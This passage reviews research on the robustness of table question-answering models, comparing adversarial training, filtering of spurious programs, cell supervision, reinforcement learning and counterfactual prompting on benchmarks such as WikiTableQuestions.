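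Retraining on the same number of plain rewordings, from the version of SAGE that isn't designed to fool the parser, would have been a useful control. Without it, we can't tell whether the adversarial questions helped because they were adversarial or whether any 56,000 extra questions would have done as well. The questions aimed at the larger parser are a partial substitute. Training on them reduced flips more evenly, by 14%, 7% and 5%, which is closer to what extra variety might do. But the share of wrong answers under SAGE fell only from 12.31% to 12.19%.

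### Training on the same changes as the test

The LETA method of Zhao and colleagues uses language models to write training examples for nearly every kind of change in ROBUT, while a simple program does the shuffling. The prompts contain examples of each change, some taken from the human annotations. The next table shows how many percentage points each change originally lowered accuracy on WikiTableQuestions and how many LETA training restored.

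| Change | TAPEX, lost | TAPEX, regained | TAPAS, lost | TAPAS, regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers replaced by synonyms | 5.9 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| Headers abbreviated | 6.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| Question reworded, word level | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Question reworded, sentence level | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Rows shuffled | 11.2 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Columns shuffled | 5.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
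| Column split | 13.4 | 3.5 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| Related columns inserted | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Inferable column deleted | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Two or three changes at once | 12.5 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 3.2 |

After adversarial training, TAPEX regained more than half of the performance it had lost to reworded headers or questions, but only about a quarter of what it had lost to shuffling and splitting. More examples can supply synonyms that were missing from the training data. Sensitivity to order seems to come partly from how the system processes a table, which would explain why TableFormer's design could remove it while training on thousands of shuffled examples did not.

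These results don't show whether the training helps against new kinds of change, because it covered the same kinds as the test. The combined changes come closest to a new attack, and on those both systems regained only about a quarter of the performance they had lost.

Zhao and colleagues' rule-based baseline reworded training questions with BERT-Attack, which replaces individual words. With this training, TAPAS gained 2.4 points on questions that people had reworded at the word level, but only 0.6 on those reworded at the sentence level. TAPEX gained 1.8 and 1.2 points. Training on word replacements seems to have helped less when people changed the structure of the sentence.

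LETA also lowered accuracy on the original questions, by 2.0 points for TAPEX and 1.8 for TAPAS. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the generated examples and to a known trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The examples did contain errors, such as a rewrite that turned "in the 1900's" into "in the nineteenth century", and evaluators rated only 63.5% of the split columns at least 4 out of 5. But the models may also have lost some answers because they stopped using shortcuts that work on the original tables, which would be a sign that the training worked. Someone could test this by checking whether the losses were concentrated on questions whose answers are in the first few rows.

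Transposed tables, in which rows and columns are exchanged, are an even harder case. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned and tested three systems on tables of this kind.

| System | Loss before fine-tuning | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| OmniTab | 57.84 points | 41.71 points |
| TAPEX | 55.36 points | 43.11 points |
| TAPAS | 60.98 points | 46.83 points |

Training on the exact change used in the test removed 22% to 28% of the performance loss. GPT-3.5 lost only 17.32 points without such training. So a gap in the fine-tuning data can't fully explain these failures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the systems need different architectures or pretraining on more varied tables.

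### Changing what training rewards

A model is also less likely to use a shortcut if training no longer rewards it. In 2017, Krishnamurthy, Dasigi and Gardner trained a parser on programs that gave the right answer on each training table. It scored 43.3% on WikiTableQuestions, compared with 34.8% for the best earlier single model, and they attributed the improvement to the design of their network.

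Mudrakarta and colleagues expected the parser's training data to contain many spurious programs, so they were surprised that most of the parser's own programs were not spurious. They learned from Pasupat that the training programs had already passed through a filter he developed with Liang, which discards programs that fail on altered tables. When they retrained the parser on unfiltered programs, it scored 36.3%.

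Without the filter, 7 of the parser's 8.5 points of improvement disappear. The remaining 1.5 points don't necessarily measure the contribution of the network's design, since the earlier model might also have improved with filtered data, or the new network might be better at using it. Mudrakarta and colleagues stress that the design was essential too. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had varied parts of the network and the number of programs per question, but they trained every version on filtered data, so their experiments could not have revealed the filter's contribution.

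The 7-point gain is in answer accuracy on ordinary test questions, which SAGE's examples raised by at most 1.0 point and LETA's lowered by about 2. The comparison is loose because the systems and benchmarks differ. Still, there is reason to expect filtering to work better. A shuffled table or reworded question keeps its old answer, so many shortcuts still give the right answer. The filter's altered tables can have new answers, which a program must also get right.

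TAPEX and similar systems give answers without programs, so they can't use such a filter. For systems trained directly on answers, Mudrakarta and colleagues proposed adding the altered tables and their new answers to the training data, but did not test this.

Another way to avoid rewarding lucky answers is to mark the correct cells. Cho and colleagues trained two systems on their baseball questions, with and without an added penalty for choosing the wrong cells. Some of the figures below are calculated from the relative gains they report.

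| System and training | Right answers | Correct set of cells | Minimum share of right answers from other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Enquirer, answers only | 13.3% | 8.3% | 38% |
| Neural Enquirer, answers and cells | 22.3% | 19.9% | 11% |
| Neural Operator, answers only | 54.6% | 34.8% | 36% |
| Neural Operator, answers and cells | 80.3% | 72.3% | 10% |

In both systems, the minimum share of correct answers that came from unmarked cells fell from more than a third to about a tenth. This is strong evidence that the marks changed how the systems reached their answers, at least on questions built from the same 21 templates. It is not evidence of robustness, because Cho and colleagues ran their perturbations only on the version of Neural Operator trained with marks.

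### Training without the attack

The best recent evidence of transfer comes from *Reasoning-Table* (2025), which trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, in several ways. The paper describes no training on shuffled tables, so shuffling was a new attack for every version of the model.

In one version, the model learned to produce only the correct answers. In another, it imitated worked solutions. A third used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question 16 times and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. (There was also a small reward for using the required format.) These are the scores on WikiTableQuestions:

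| Training | Original | Columns shuffled | Rows shuffled | Both shuffled | Loss from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.27% | 56.80% | 51.56% | 47.26% | 10.01 |
| Answers only | 57.21% | 53.61% | 48.82% | 46.38% | 10.83 |
| Worked solutions | 72.35% | 68.46% | 64.70% | 57.66% | 14.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.75% | 70.31% | 68.58% | 66.80% | 5.95 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 75.46% | 74.50% | 70.80% | 68.20% | 7.26 |

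The models in the third and fourth rows are almost equally accurate on the original tables, but shuffling lowered the imitator's accuracy more than twice as much as the other model's. A similar difference appeared in separate models trained on WikiTableQuestions alone, when the tables were in CSV format instead of the Markdown used in training. The imitator's accuracy fell from 74.88% to 69.44%, while that of the model trained by reinforcement stayed at 76.35%.

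The versions also differed on AIT-QA, a benchmark of airline-industry tables that was not in the training data. Qwen scored 86.21% on it before this training. Learning from answers or worked solutions reduced that to about 62%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.32%. Imitating answers and solutions seems to have taught the model habits that suited the training benchmarks but hurt it elsewhere.

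It is a little surprising that reinforcement learning did so well, because it also rewards shortcuts. Picking the first row gets the same reward as comparing the numbers when both give the right answer. Perhaps writing out a comparison gives the right answer on more of the training tables than any single shortcut, so training reinforces it more often. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

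*Reasoning-Table* also tried a modern version of marking cells, adding a reward when the cells cited in the model's reasoning matched the correct ones. This reward, given only when the answer was also right, raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions from 80.35% to 80.95%. The paper's text reports a similar gain on TAT-QA, but its results table shows a slight fall, from 79.62% to 79.47%. Cho and colleagues' systems had much more room to improve because they initially chose the wrong cells for most questions.

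These robustness tests all keep the correct answer the same. *Reasoning-Table* reports no tests in which edited values change the answer, and it does not search for the worst order of rows and columns. Such a search could start from orders found for other models, because Dong and colleagues report that orders that fool one model also tend to fool others.

Changing a model's input can also make its answers more consistent on shuffled tables without training it on them. TAMO's answers became more consistent even though Li and colleagues left their training tables in the original order. When Zeng and colleagues shuffled both rows and columns, TAMO kept 50.6% of its answers and its successor RoTA kept 55.0%. But RoTA lost 8.1 points of accuracy and TAMO only 6.6, so RoTA scored higher on shuffled tables because it was more accurate to begin with.

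Search engines find tables using numerical summaries of them. *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's training objective matters more than its size for keeping these summaries stable when a table is reordered. Further training raised one model's stability score under column shuffling from 0.22 to 0.61. This result may not carry over to question answering, since finding a table is a different task from answering a question about it.

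### Counterfactual statements without retraining

*CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals when a model answers a question, with no additional training. It first turns the question into a statement with a provisional answer, such as "France won the most gold medals". It then writes a contrasting statement, such as "Some nation won more gold medals than France". The model checks each statement against the table, collecting evidence and proposing an answer each time. If the two answers differ, CRAFT compares how well the evidence supports each, and in close cases it tests each answer against the other's evidence.

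CRAFT averaged 82.4% on WikiTableQuestions across four language models, compared with 77.7% for the best earlier method. With GPT-5-mini it scored 87.8%, higher than most recent systems, but GPT-5-mini scored 85.2% when it answered the questions directly.

The counterfactual part of CRAFT accounts for little of the largest improvement. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.1% with the earlier method, 79.9% with only CRAFT's first statement, and 81.4% with both statements. The contrasting statement therefore added 1.5 points, and it added 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Pan and colleagues did show that the two-statement method beats a vote among three ordinary attempts by 3.8 points, so the improvement isn't just a result of trying more than once.

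CRAFT changes the statements but not the tables, and the main experiments use the original benchmark tables. Checking a second statement could reveal a misread number, but it would not necessarily reveal a memorized answer. A model that has memorized that Russia won the most golds can reject the statement about France, accept the contrasting statement and answer "Russia" both times without comparing any numbers in the table.
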